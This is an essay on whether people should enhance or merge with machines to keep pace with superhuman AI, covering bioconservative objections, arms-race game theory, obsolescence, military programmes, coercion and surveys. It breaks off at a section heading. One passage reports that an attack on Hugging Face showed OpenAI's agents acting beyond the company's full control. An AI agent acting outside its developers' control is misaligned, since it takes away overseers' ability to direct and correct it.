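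1. People can afford to refuse enhancement only while they have no stronger rival.
2. Superhuman AI will be a stronger rival.
3. So people can no longer afford to refuse.

History gives the first premise some support. Japan's rulers kept tight control of guns for more than two centuries, and this didn't endanger the country until American warships arrived in 1853. But Japan responded by acquiring modern ships and weapons, and didn't need to make its sailors stronger. A threat can stop a country from standing still without requiring it to change people's bodies.

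The argument therefore needs another premise, that enhancement would protect people from AI. No drug, implant or genetic method now available comes close to doing that. Supporters can reply that even a small chance is worth taking when survival is at stake. That is true only if the same effort wouldn't improve the odds more in some other way. The reply also assumes that trying does no harm, but AI companies could use the same enhancements.

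A cleverer defence of enhancement compares it with vaccination. A vaccine gives healthy people immunity they lack, and Sandel doesn't object to preventing illness. If AI is as dangerous as a plague, an implant that protected people from it might seem just as acceptable. But doctors give vaccines to whole populations only after trials show that they work, and AI, unlike a plague, has makers who can change their plans.

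If enhancement did work, some bioconservative arguments would hold up better than others. It would be hard to argue that humility and variety matter more than escaping slavery. Habermas's exception for serious disease might even cover enhancement, since a child would presumably agree to an alteration that kept her free. Fukuyama's argument would hold up best, because people who relied on enhanced protectors would still have to worry about what those protectors thought of them.

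### What refusal requires

Sandel's later book probably has the best short statement of the bioconservative answer. America's *The Case Against Perfection II* quotes his claim that changing our nature to fit our world is "the deepest form of disempowerment". He argues that people who do it stop thinking critically about the world and lose the impulse to improve it. Applied to AI, the argument is that people build the machines and can decide what to build, so if the machines threaten them, they should limit the machines before they change themselves.

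This argument also has a missing premise. Refusal is safe only if people can govern AI, or if AI turns out to be harmless without much governing. Putting the two missing premises together gives four cases:

| | Enhancement would work in time | Enhancement would not work in time |
|---|---|---|
| **People can govern AI, or AI is harmless** | Enhancement is optional and refusal is safe | Refusal is safe and enhancement adds no protection |
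| **AI is dangerous and nobody can govern it** | The necessity reply succeeds | Neither enhancement nor refusal protects anyone |

The evidence on today's methods puts us in the right-hand column, where the necessity reply fails whether or not AI is dangerous. Bioconservatives therefore win that argument, but in the bottom right-hand case the danger from AI remains. People who refuse enhancement to preserve human life as it is would also have to stop anyone from building AI that nobody can govern, which is why many critics of merging also want to slow AI down.

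It is unclear how well people will be able to govern AI. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI did not fully control its agents, though the company could still pause some of its training afterwards. That pause is weak evidence of what rivals would do or how a much more capable system would behave.

AI could also take most people's jobs without physically harming anyone. In that case, neither refusing enhancement nor using today's enhancements would protect their income.

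Refusing enhancement now also doesn't have to rule it out permanently. Bioconservatives accept medical research, so implants and gene therapies would continue to improve for patients, and a later generation could reconsider if the methods became powerful enough. A temporary refusal could satisfy someone who only wants to survive AI, but it wouldn't satisfy Sandel and Habermas, because their objections don't depend on how well the technology works.

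### The charge that merging would end humanity

Since 2025, religious and secular organisations have mostly asked how to protect people from AI. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova*, from January 2025, describes human intelligence as embodied and relational and warns against equating it with what machines do. On that view, a mind moved onto a computer would lose part of what made it human. The *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. The earlier encyclical offers a precedent for refusing to enter the race, since it asked employers and governments to treat workers justly rather than asking workers to keep up with the machinery.

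Secular humanists can reach similar conclusions without believing in God or a fixed human nature. Humanists International, a federation of non-religious groups, adopted a declaration in Luxembourg in 2025 stating that AI must never displace human judgement. A transhumanist could agree, as long as the people making those judgements were allowed to have implants.

Torres is much more hostile to merging and opposes it on populist grounds. Torres sides with "Team Human" against technology billionaires and predicts that they will never let the masses join them in a digital afterlife. Torres's evidence is mostly that billionaires already live in gated communities and have bunkers. But companies often get rich by selling to everyone, so they might sell implants widely too. They would have less reason to if an implant's main value was power over people who lacked one.

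Torres also accuses Altman of being a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthumans to replace humanity. The argument in Truthdig amounts to this:

1. A full merge would turn people into digital beings.
2. Digital beings would not belong to the human species.
3. People who stayed biological would be enslaved and die out.
4. So a full merge would end humanity.

The first premise is true of uploading, in which a computer would run a copy of someone's mind. Altman has said he would love that, and he signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies. This is good evidence of what he wants for himself. But he has also described brain electrodes as a kind of merge, and they don't turn anyone into software. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres doesn't believe him, partly because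 Altman told the *New Yorker* the same year that winning means people "crazy uplevel".

The third premise has less support. Altman's remark about enslavement described a future without a merge, whereas Torres applies it to people left out of one. Torres also expects the merge to leave out most people. If so, most of humanity would still be alive and biological afterward, and would die out only if the AI or the merged elite then destroyed or displaced it. That is a reason to fear what a powerful minority might do, but the merge alone wouldn't cause extinction.

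Some transhumanists don't mind leaving human nature behind. Discover's *the most dangerous idea in the world* agrees with Fukuyama that enhancement threatens what we are, and argues that we should "raze human nature itself" to reduce suffering and death. Bostrom's argument about the visitor from space suggests a calmer version of this view. If uploaded people were conscious, kept their memories and still loved their children, the biological species might disappear without anyone having died. But if the uploads felt nothing, everyone uploaded would be dead. Schneider points out that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, so the charge of extinction is a serious objection to uploading everyone.

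The charge is a poor objection to milder enhancements, and Torres doesn't use it that way. Torres approves of technologies that improve the human condition, and gives pacemakers and cochlear implants as examples of technology already joined to people's bodies. Like the worries about personal identity, the charge becomes relevant only if most of someone's thinking takes place in a machine.

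## Why enhancement could become a race that leaves people worse off

Someone who doesn't share the bioconservatives' respect for human nature can still worry about a race. If people enhance themselves to get ahead of one another, they may all pay for it and end up in the same order as before, like the families in Sandel's growth hormone example. The danger is greatest when most of an enhancement's value comes from being ahead of others, and when a better version soon erases that lead.

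### Positional and absolute goods

A positional good is valuable mainly because other people have less of it, while an absolute good benefits its owner however much of it others have. Anomaly and Johnson use height and a healthy heart as examples in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*. Tall men may find it easier to attract partners, but they would lose that advantage if every man grew by the same amount. A healthy heart is just as useful when everyone else has one too.

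Most mental abilities help people compete and also benefit them in other ways. A lawyer with a better memory may win cases at the expense of other lawyers, and she may also enjoy remembering the novels she reads. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, accept that a "cognitive 'arms race'" would waste time and money if mental ability were purely positional, since every gain would cause someone else an equal loss. But they argue that a good memory or a creative mind is valuable even when everyone has one, and that smarter people could solve problems that affect everybody.

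The two kinds of value are hard to separate in practice. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises a man's income by 2.1 percent and a woman's by 3.6 percent. At that rate, the five points that embryo selection might add would raise a man's income by about 10 percent and a woman's by about 18 percent. But some of that increase may come from getting a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and that part would disappear if the whole population gained five points.

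### Two workers and one job

A simple game shows how the race can trap people. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Ann and Bea are equally able and want the same job, so each has an even chance of getting it. Enhancing takes money, time and risk, which together count as a loss of 2. If only one of them enhances, she is certain to get the job. That certainty is worth 3 more to her than an even chance, and the other is left 3 worse off. Whoever enhances also gets an absolute benefit, b. The table compares each result with neither of them enhancing.

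| | Bea declines | Bea enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann declines** | Ann 0, Bea 0 | Ann −3, Bea 1 + b |
| **Ann enhances** | Ann 1 + b, Bea −3 | Ann −2 + b, Bea −2 + b |

Suppose b is 0. If Bea declines, Ann gets 1 by enhancing and 0 by declining. If Bea enhances, Ann gets −2 by enhancing and −3 by declining. Ann therefore does better by enhancing whether or not Bea does, and the same is true for Bea. If both enhance, they each end up with −2 instead of 0, and each still has an even chance of getting the job. This is a collective action problem because each woman's rational choice leads to a result that both would rather avoid.

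An absolute benefit, b, makes the loss smaller. If b is 1, each ends up at −1. If b is greater than 2, both are better off than if neither had enhanced, even though they are still competing.

If an AI system gets the job whatever the two women do, each loses her even chance of it, which was worth 3. She is then at −3 if she declines and −5 + b if she enhances. Enhancing can no longer help her get the job, so it is worth it only if b exceeds 2.

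Supporters of enhancement have a more hopeful case in mind, in which AI beats ordinary workers but loses to enhanced ones. If b is 0 and both women decline, the AI takes the job and each ends up at −3. If both enhance, they keep their even chances and each ends up at −2. There is no trap in this case because enhancing is the better choice for both of them.

When the AI improves, they need a second upgrade, which would bring them to −4 each, worse than if they had given up the job at the start. They might buy it anyway, because they can't recover what they spent on the first, and paying 2 more to save 3 seems worthwhile. The same reasoning would justify a third. Wages earned between upgrades might cover the cost if the upgrades were years apart, but are much less likely to if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

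### Benefits that spread to other people

The philosopher Allen Buchanan would say that the game leaves out the main benefits of enhancement. In *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* (2008), he argues that the enhancements most likely to spread are those that make people more productive. These can make a whole society richer, so one person can gain without others losing.

Some enhancements might also become more useful as more people have them, which economists call a network effect. The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012) quotes Buchanan's comparison with reading, in which the only literate person in the world would have some advantage over everyone else but would live in a much poorer world than one where billions of people can read. *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), a review of his book of the same name, calls his claim that many biomedical enhancements would work this way a conjecture.

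Adding benefits of this kind to the game can reverse the result. Suppose b is 1 and each woman also gains 1.5 from the other's enhancement, perhaps because a cleverer colleague has better ideas. If both enhance, each ends up at −2 + 1 + 1.5, or 0.5, so both are better off even though they are still racing for the job.

If AI has already taken the job, the opposite problem arises with the same numbers. Enhancing costs Ann 2 and produces 2.5, but 1.5 of that goes to Bea. Bea faces the same choice, so neither enhances, though each would be 0.5 better off if both did. This is the economic argument for a subsidy. Bostrom and Roache (2009) suggest in *Smart Policy* that it might be efficient to pay for poor people's enhancements, as governments already pay for education.

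Lower prices would help too. Bostrom and Sandberg expect legal enhancements to become cheaper and safer in the long run. If b was 1 and the cost in the original game fell from 2 to 0.5, two enhanced workers would each gain 0.5 instead of losing 1.

The evidence that enhancement would bring large shared benefits is thin. Bostrom and Roache report that biomedical methods typically improve performance on a test task by 10 to 20 percent, but that it is unclear how much of this would carry over to real work. Their hope for society comes partly from economic models of lead in drinking water, which predict significant losses from a drop of even a few IQ points. They infer that a gain of the same size would bring similar benefits. This is plausible, but it assumes that an enhancement would affect people's lives in the same way as avoiding lead exposure.

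Bostrom and Roache also mention that more intelligent people cooperate more often in experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Ann and Bea's when b is 0. A more intelligent population might therefore be better at avoiding a pointless race. But the experiments compared people who already differed in ability, so they don't show that enhancing someone would make them more cooperative.

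### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

Robert Sparrow thinks people could regret enhancement even if it brought them real absolute benefits. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, compares the enhanced to people who buy a new phone and find that a better one comes out a few months later. They can replace the phone, but they may be stuck with the enhancement. His argument runs roughly like this:

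1. Enhancement technology improves rapidly and continuously.
2. The progress doesn't accelerate into a singularity.
3. People can't update some of the most powerful enhancements.
4. People still compete for jobs, power and status.
5. So each enhanced generation soon falls behind the next, and stays behind for life.
6. This loss may outweigh the absolute benefits of being enhanced.
7. If it does, people have good reason to prefer that nobody can get those enhancements.

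Sparrow uses "rapid" to mean about as fast as consumer electronics improve. The best enhancement available would look clunky within five years, and within ten it would be embarrassingly out of date and might not work at all. He doesn't object to slow improvement. If people could enjoy their enhancements for three or four decades before younger people overtook them, life would be much as it is now.

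Several things could prevent people from updating an enhancement. Parents can alter or select an embryo only once. A neural implant might work well only if surgeons put it in during childhood, while the brain is still adaptable. Audiologists like to fit deaf children with cochlear implants early for this reason. In adults, earlier surgery may have left scars or removed tissue that a newer device needs. Sparrow imagines people who have a USB port installed in the neck, which damages the nerves they would need for a faster connector. Others might spend all their savings on one enhancement and be unable to afford the next.

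People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their abilities relative to others. Sparrow suggests that in the enhanced rat race, that period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would have to work furiously while they were ahead, then spend decades losing out to people only slightly younger. The figure of two or three years is an illustration, not a forecast from data. How short the peak became would depend heavily on whether employers still valued experience, which an enhanced 22-year-old would lack.

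The race would affect even people who don't care about winning. A man who enhances his memory just for pleasure can still lose his job to someone with a better memory. He may also feel what Sparrow calls option regret, in which the thought of a better choice spoils the one he made. Younger colleagues would remind him of that better choice every day, and a culture that taught people never to be satisfied with their abilities would make the regret harder to bear. Sparrow adds that longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend the extra years behind others.

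Some people might even end up worse off than if they had never enhanced themselves. Sparrow imagines someone who never learns to read because an implant connects them directly to the internet. If the maker goes out of business and nobody sells the batteries, that person can't turn to books instead.

Parents would face an especially unpleasant choice about when to conceive. The longer they wait, the better the enhancement they can give their child, but if they wait too long they won't have a child at all. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) gives the example of a child conceived in 2035, whose genetic enhancements are much better than those of a child conceived in 2030 but worse than those of one conceived in 2040, so there is never a right moment to conceive. Sparrow accepts that many of these children might get used to being obsolete, since people adapt remarkably well to what they can't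 change, and that nobody can study how they would feel until they exist.

### Whether to ban enhancements that people can't update

Sparrow distinguishes between asking people whether they would use an enhancement if it were available and asking whether they would like it to be available. Someone could sensibly be willing to use it but prefer that it not be available. Ann is in this position when b is 0. She enhances because Bea can, but would be better off if neither could.

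Leaving people free to choose therefore doesn't always give them what they want. Sparrow thinks a majority who would rather avoid the race may be justified in restricting everyone's access to enhancements that can't be updated. Governments could refuse to fund the research, prohibit it, or use the rules that already govern surgeons, doctors and pharmacists. He thinks useful technologies can be stopped, because societies have often failed to develop things they had the science to make. A ban doesn't have to work perfectly, just as laws against murder don't. He doesn't name any enhancement to ban now, but thinks his argument gives strong reasons to be wary of genetic enhancement and to design implants that surgeons can safely remove and replace.

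Anomaly and Johnson warn that a ban on enhancement could be worse than the race. Black-market enhancements would probably be more expensive and less reliable, and rich people could still buy them at home or abroad, so inequality would grow. Anomaly has a commercial interest through Herasight, but the warning is fair. In the game, a ban that only Ann obeys leaves her at −3. A ban would be easier to enforce against brain surgery than against pills, and hardest to enforce against parents who fly abroad for IVF.

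Sparrow challenges Buchanan's hope that everyone would share the benefits, arguing that people with different generations of enhancement might not be able to work together, much as old software can't open new files. The network effects would then shrink, and an older enhancement could become less useful as other people stopped using it. Falling prices wouldn't solve the problem, because a given feature gets cheaper but each new version costs about as much as the last one did when it was new. A government that promised everyone equal enhancement would have to upgrade the whole population every few years, which would be impossible where the enhancement was genetic.

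Buchanan could reply that people don't need the latest version of an enhancement to be better off. Few people with a five-year-old phone would rather have no phone. Sparrow responds that people care about how they compare with others as well as what they have. He points to research in which rising average incomes in rich countries didn't make people correspondingly happier, though he concedes that researchers still dispute this finding. Even if the finding is right, it is a weak reason to ban an enhancement that also protects people's health.

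Other critics attack the assumption of rapid progress. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls it an empirical speculation. Sparrow is also sceptical, but argues that people who expect genetic enhancement to matter within the next couple of decades have to assume rapid progress, and so have to accept what follows. He has a point, but progress could also be fast for a while and then stop, and the people enhanced last would then never become obsolete. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that defenders of enhancement need to deal with rapid obsolescence, but regards it as one drawback among others rather than a decisive objection.

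The condition about the singularity matters most for keeping pace with AI, because many people who want to merge with machines expect something like a singularity, and Sparrow's argument doesn't directly address that future. But AI could make enhanced people obsolete even without competition from younger humans. A worker whose implant was good enough to compete with the AI of 2030 might be outclassed by the AI of 2032, and would then have the same reasons to regret the surgery.

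### Implants and embryos today

Embryo selection meets Sparrow's condition that an enhancement can't be updated later, but it isn't improving fast enough to create a rat race. The expected gain from choosing among ten embryos was estimated at about 3 IQ points in 2019 and about 7 in 2026. If both estimates are right, the gain has grown by less than 0.6 points a year. At that rate, a child born from a selected embryo would have an expected advantage of only about 3 points over one selected five years earlier. Choosing among hundreds of embryos or editing many genes at once could change this, but neither is available.

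Implants have improved much faster, but a lot of the progress is in software, which a company can update without more surgery. Casey Harrell's decoder became more accurate while he kept the same electrodes. An implant that connects its user to an AI system could also switch to a newer model. The electrodes are harder to replace, so Sparrow's argument applies more to them than to the rest of the system. The people who use implants today are patients, and they aren't competing with one another.

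An implant can become obsolete without any race, though, as happened to people with artificial vision. The American company Second Sight made a retinal implant called the Argus II. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to electrodes in the eye, letting blind people see patterns of light. The company stopped making it in 2019 to concentrate on a newer brain implant, and laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it ran short of money. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's implants in their eyes and could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. If a device failed, its owner had to choose between leaving it in the eye and having surgery to remove it.

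These patients resemble Sparrow's imagined reader whose implant stops working, except that they had not given up a healthy ability to get the device. A healthy person who let an existing skill decline would have more to lose. The case also shows that an implant can become obsolete without rapid technical progress, because the company behind it can run out of money.

### Competition between states

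Countries can fall into the same trap as Ann and Bea, and there is no world government to enforce a ban. The trap is worst for purely military enhancements. A soldier who can fight longer without sleep is valuable mostly because enemy soldiers can't, so b is close to 0. If both armies enhance their soldiers, each has paid for the drugs or implants and accepted the medical risks without gaining an advantage.

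Defence planners already treat human ability as something countries compete over. In 2021, the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a discussion paper that argues the winners of future wars will be those who best combine people and machines. It commits neither country to a programme. France's military ethics committee approved research on augmented soldiers in December 2020 but set limits, including protection for their free will and their return to civilian life. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said that other countries might not share France's scruples and that France had to be prepared.

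The French limits suggest a way out of the trap. A government can count harm to its own soldiers against an enhancement, which makes b negative. In the game, if b is below −1, declining is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that cares enough about its soldiers therefore doesn't need a treaty to refuse the most harmful enhancements. But it may still worry about losing a war, and a larger military advantage from enhancement would make refusing harder.

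Military programmes are more modest than talk of super-soldiers suggests. In 2019, DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded six teams to develop brain interfaces that healthy service members could use without surgery, with controlling drones as one proposed use. The funding shows that the United States wanted such devices, but not that its soldiers use them. John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, claimed in 2020 that China had run tests on its soldiers in the hope of enhancing them biologically, but he published no evidence. Such a claim can increase the pressure to compete even if it is false.

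Armed forces have more experience with drugs. American air force pilots have taken dextroamphetamine to stay awake on long missions. Bostrom and Sandberg cite experiments that tested modafinil on aviators in a helicopter simulator and the amino acid tyrosine on cadets in a combat training course. These are mostly attempts to keep tired or stressed people working normally, which is where stimulants seem to help most, so they are poor evidence that any country can make a rested soldier much more capable.

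AI could remove the military advantage of enhancement, as it removed the job in the game. If autonomous weapons decide battles, an army gains little by enhancing the soldiers they replace. Commanders would still have to decide when to use the weapons, and a government might want to enhance those commanders. But improving their judgement would be more useful than improving their speed, which the weapons would soon surpass.

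Economic competition is less likely to leave people worse off, because a more productive country can sell better goods and share its discoveries. Buchanan expects governments to take an interest in enhancements that raise productivity, as they do in education. A government could therefore pay for enhancements that Sparrow would ban. A ban could end the race among a country's own citizens, but they might still lose work to enhanced people abroad. Agreements between countries would also be difficult to check, because inspectors can visit a fertility clinic but can't easily find out which drugs a rival's pilots took before a flight.

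## Pressure on people who decline, and what could protect them

Some people will refuse to enhance themselves even if governments never agree to stop an enhancement race. Few of them are likely to be ordered to take a drug or get an implant. They are more likely to lose promotions to enhanced colleagues. Laws can often stop employers from requiring an implant, but they rarely stop employers from preferring people who already have one.

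### Orders, threats, conditions and hints

An air traffic controller who doesn't want a brain implant could come under pressure in several ways. If she served in the air force, an officer could order her to get one, and a court martial could punish her for refusing. A civilian manager could threaten to dismiss her, and a prospective employer could make an implant a condition of employment. Even without an order or a threat, she could face indirect pressure from competition or expectation, for example if she noticed that controllers with implants handle more aircraft and get the better shifts.

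Ethicists often call indirect pressure "implicit" coercion, as *tDCS for Memory Enhancement* does, and use "explicit" coercion only for demands by parents, armed forces or employers. The term "implicit coercion" implies that indirect pressure is a kind of coercion, which philosophers dispute.

Pressure to enhance can change form as it spreads. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* describes a hypothetical transport company that gets its drivers to take drugs for wakefulness. Its vehicles travel further with fewer stops, so rival firms have to demand the same of their own drivers or risk going out of business. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a scenario in which some people enhance themselves voluntarily, other people's objections fade, and a government that sees how productive the enhanced have become makes enhancement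 compulsory.

These cases are imagined, but employers do have a motive to encourage enhancement. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* (Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf, 2026) points out that some already give staff caffeine and better computers to get more work out of them. They might encourage brain stimulation for the same reason, and could even set working hours by measured mental effort instead of by the clock. Workers might also feel compelled to enhance themselves without being prompted, to compete with enhanced colleagues, robots or AI agents.

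### When a demand is a threat

It matters whether pressure counts as coercion because coercion can invalidate consent and excuse what someone does under it. Most modern accounts of coercion start from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Kiener explains in the encyclopaedia entry *Coercion*. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. To tell the two apart, we need a baseline to compare the proposal with. Nozick describes a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, and a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen.

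Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick makes the comparison with whichever of the two the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

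If a manager tells the controller to get an implant or leave, the demand is a threat on the statistical baseline, because it leaves her worse off than she would normally expect to be. But suppose that ten years later nearly every controller has an implant, and the airport tells an unenhanced applicant that it will hire her if she gets one too. She would normally have no chance of the job without an implant, so this counts as an offer. On this baseline, a demand looks less coercive as it becomes more common, which is also when refusing does the most harm to the person who refuses.

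AI can change the baseline in the same way. An employer might plan to replace the controller with an AI system and then say she can stay if she gets an implant. She would be better off than she had expected. We could call this a threat only if we could show that she was entitled to keep her job without the implant.

Alan Wertheimer, a later philosopher of coercion, makes that kind of moral judgement part of the definition. On his "two-pronged" theory, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. Most workers pressed to get an implant could easily meet the second condition, since the surgical risk falls mainly on them. The harder question is whether the demand is wrongful. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who makes the same threat to get an employee to fulfil their duties. Only the demand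 for sex is wrongful, and therefore coercive on this view.

A demand for brain surgery is much closer to the demand for sex, because paying someone a wage doesn't normally entitle an employer to control what happens inside their body. But a hospital can reasonably require its nurses to be vaccinated, because vaccines carry little risk and protect patients. It might also reasonably require exhausted surgeons to take a safe pill that stopped them from making fatal mistakes, but an employer couldn't reasonably require an implant that made an office worker slightly faster.

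### Losing to a rival

Now suppose that Bea gets an implant by choice. Her employer has never mentioned implants, but keeps her and dismisses Ann, who declined one. Almost no theory of coercion implies that Bea coerced Ann, because Bea made no demand. Most theorists also think that only a person or group can coerce someone, so circumstances alone can't.

Nozick's later work gives a strong argument for treating this as ordinary competition. He argues that when other people's actions limit someone's choices, whether she acts voluntarily depends on whether they had a right to act as they did. Bea has a right to improve herself, and the employer has a right to hire the better worker. When literacy spread, people who couldn't read lost their chance at many jobs, and a courier without a smartphone would struggle to find work today. Yet it would be odd to say that readers and phone owners coerce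 everyone else. Libertarians would add that a law stopping Bea from enhancing herself would be the real coercion.

Critics can reply that people may have no real choice even if nobody in particular is to blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive if the only alternative was unacceptable, even if the person making the offer had not caused the predicament. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes Ann Cudd's view that the structure of an economy can coerce workers without anyone intending it. It also sets out an argument by G.A. Cohen that applies to enhancement. Any one worker might be able to escape bad conditions by taking one of a few better jobs, but workers as a group are not free to leave if there aren't enough of those jobs for everyone. Similarly, one person without an implant might find a job that doesn't reward having one, but a million people in the same position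 could not all do so.

The comparison with reading also overlooks many differences. Governments teach children to read at public expense, and keeping the skill doesn't depend on any company staying in business. A courier can leave the phone at home on Sundays, but an implant requires surgery and leaves its owner dependent on a company for repairs, as happened to people with Second Sight's retinal implants. If enhancement were as safe, cheap and permanent as literacy, the comparison would be much more convincing.

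David Zimmerman's account of coercion comes closest to the worry about AI companies. He argues that a wage offer is coercive if workers would strongly prefer another feasible situation and the people making the offer prevent them from having it. A company could meet this description if its AI took people's jobs, it blocked their other ways of earning a living, and it then sold them implants to make them employable again. This is easy to imagine because OpenAI sells AI that does people's work and invests in Merge Labs, but Merge Labs has no implant to sell and nobody is in this position yet.

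Lawrence Alexander objects that Zimmerman's test would make almost every wage offer coercive, because any employer who could give workers its capital but doesn't "prevents" them from having something better. The test is more convincing when a company takes a specific action, such as lobbying against a law that would have kept other jobs open.

Losing to Bea is therefore not coercion, though it may be unfair and very harmful. Calling it coercion could make things worse for Ann. If competitive pressure invalidated her consent, a surgeon would have to refuse her an implant even if she decided it was her best chance of keeping her job. It is better to treat her consent as valid and try to improve her alternatives.

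### What surveys show about pressure

The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults for *AI and Human Enhancement*, a report published in March 2022. Sixty percent thought that if brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one. Only 20 percent would want one for themselves, and 78 percent would not.

Respondents were predicting how other people would feel about a device that didn't exist, and just 5 percent had heard a lot about the idea. Still, 62 percent thought brain chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, while only 24 percent thought they would improve decisions. A productivity gain would give employers a reason to want the chips even if they didn't improve the judgement people need to control AI. The 20 percent who wanted an implant could also be enough to start a competition that puts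 pressure on everyone else.

Some reporting made the public sound much keener on brain implants than Pew's findings did. In *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, Vanian (2022) wrote that six in ten Americans would consider an implant if they could turn it off. Pew had found that 59 percent would consider widespread use more acceptable if people could turn the implants off, which doesn't mean they would want one themselves.

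Pew had asked 4,726 adults similar questions in 2016, according to Digital Trends. About two-thirds did not want a brain chip. The figure was higher in the later survey, but the wording had changed, so opposition may have grown by less than the difference between the two figures. UPI (2016) reported that 73 percent of the 2016 respondents expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would be able to get them at first, and 63 percent thought that enhanced people would feel superior.

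Pill users already face a version of this pressure. In *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, 56 percent of students agreed that taking drugs to think better might raise the standard universities expect. Yet in an earlier study by the same team, under 3 percent considered it justifiable to take the drugs just because others did. Students can believe that drug use raises the standard for everyone without thinking this excuses it, and they may be reluctant to admit that other people's choices influence them. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf cite another Swiss survey in which more than 90 percent of students were prepared to try new products that raised IQ, so much of students' current restraint may reflect doubts about whether the pills work.

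Few people accept a duty to enhance, even in jobs where mistakes can kill. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a review, describes a survey of 80 British students. Only one agreed that people in professions such as medicine and flying might be morally obliged to improve their performance with drugs, and 44 percent completely disagreed. The sample was small and unrepresentative, though, and patients might answer differently.

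There is less evidence about workers, and much of it concerns fatigue. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* reports that the US Air Force has approved modafinil for its pilots and that researchers have tried it on emergency doctors at the end of a night shift. Surgeons writing in a medical journal thought such drugs might one day be required. Participants in focus groups run by Dutch researchers named peer pressure and employers' demands as major concerns about enhancement.

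In a Japanese survey that Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf cite, about 20 percent of people were willing to use enhancement technologies, and 80 percent tolerated other people's use and saw no need for a ban. A race to enhance could grow from roughly this mixture, because a minority is willing to start and most people wouldn't stop them. AI might make that minority larger. We can't estimate by how much from Pew's 2022 survey, because Pew published it eight months before ChatGPT came out and didn't ask whether people would get an implant to keep up with machines. In a good new survey, researchers would put that question to workers who already compete with AI, and ask what they would do if half their colleagues had accepted an implant.

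### Soldiers under orders

Soldiers have less freedom to refuse than almost any other adult. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025), Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues asked 33 people from eight countries which problems AI-based enhancement would cause for armed forces. At a workshop in 2022, a group of 20 placed coercion and consent among the problems likely to matter most in five to ten years. Commanders would have to decide whether each enhancement was compulsory or optional.

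Even when enhancement is optional, people might not feel free to decline it. Soldiers may fear that refusing will lose them a promotion, and others in their unit may see them as disloyal or less prepared. Refusal can also put comrades in danger, because soldiers under fire depend on each other. Kiener mentions a similar debate about kidney donation, where someone may see no morally acceptable alternative to giving a kidney to a spouse. The pressure is intense in both cases, but part of it comes from caring about the other person, not just from what others impose.

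An order is different because the army can punish refusal. On a moralised theory such as Wertheimer's, a lawful order may not be coercion if the state has a right to give it. Volunteers, unlike conscripts, agree to obey when they enlist, which gives the state some authority over their bodies, and armies have long required vaccinations. But nobody who enlists today knowingly agrees to brain surgery for a device that doesn't exist.

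A sensible rule would let commanders order only enhancements that carry little risk and that wear off or can be safely removed before the soldier leaves the service. The army would have to pay for maintenance and removal for as long as a veteran needed them. Under American law, only the president can waive the requirement for a soldier's consent to an unapproved drug for a military operation, but that protection ends once regulators approve the drug for that purpose. The most useful change would be to extend the protection to any enhancement that a soldier doesn't medically need, approved or not.

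### Children who cannot choose

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence, as Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*. Nobody is forcing Wang to do this, but his plan shows how the wish to keep pace with AI can affect children not yet born, who would be too young to refuse.

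Parents routinely decide on medical treatment for small children. If enhancement implants worked best in a young brain, as cochlear implants do, waiting until the child could decide would reduce the benefit. But nobody has shown that an implant makes any healthy person think better, let alone a child. Until someone does, early surgery offers the child little benefit and could do a lot of harm. Wang may also have a long wait, since the founders of Merge Labs talk in terms of decades.

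Teenagers are a harder case than young children. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation to Enhance Cognitive Performance of Healthy Minors* notes that most writers agree young children can't decide about enhancement but disagree about whether teenagers can. A 16-year-old might understand the risks of a stimulation headset quite well and want it anyway because everyone in her class has one.

Member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. A brochure by UNESCO's national commissions explains that, under the Recommendation, healthy children should not receive neurotechnology just to optimise their performance. The Recommendation allows medical uses and well-tested help for students with learning difficulties. If a country put this into law, Wang could not carry out his plan there,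 but he could take his family elsewhere.

### People who could not enhance if they wanted to

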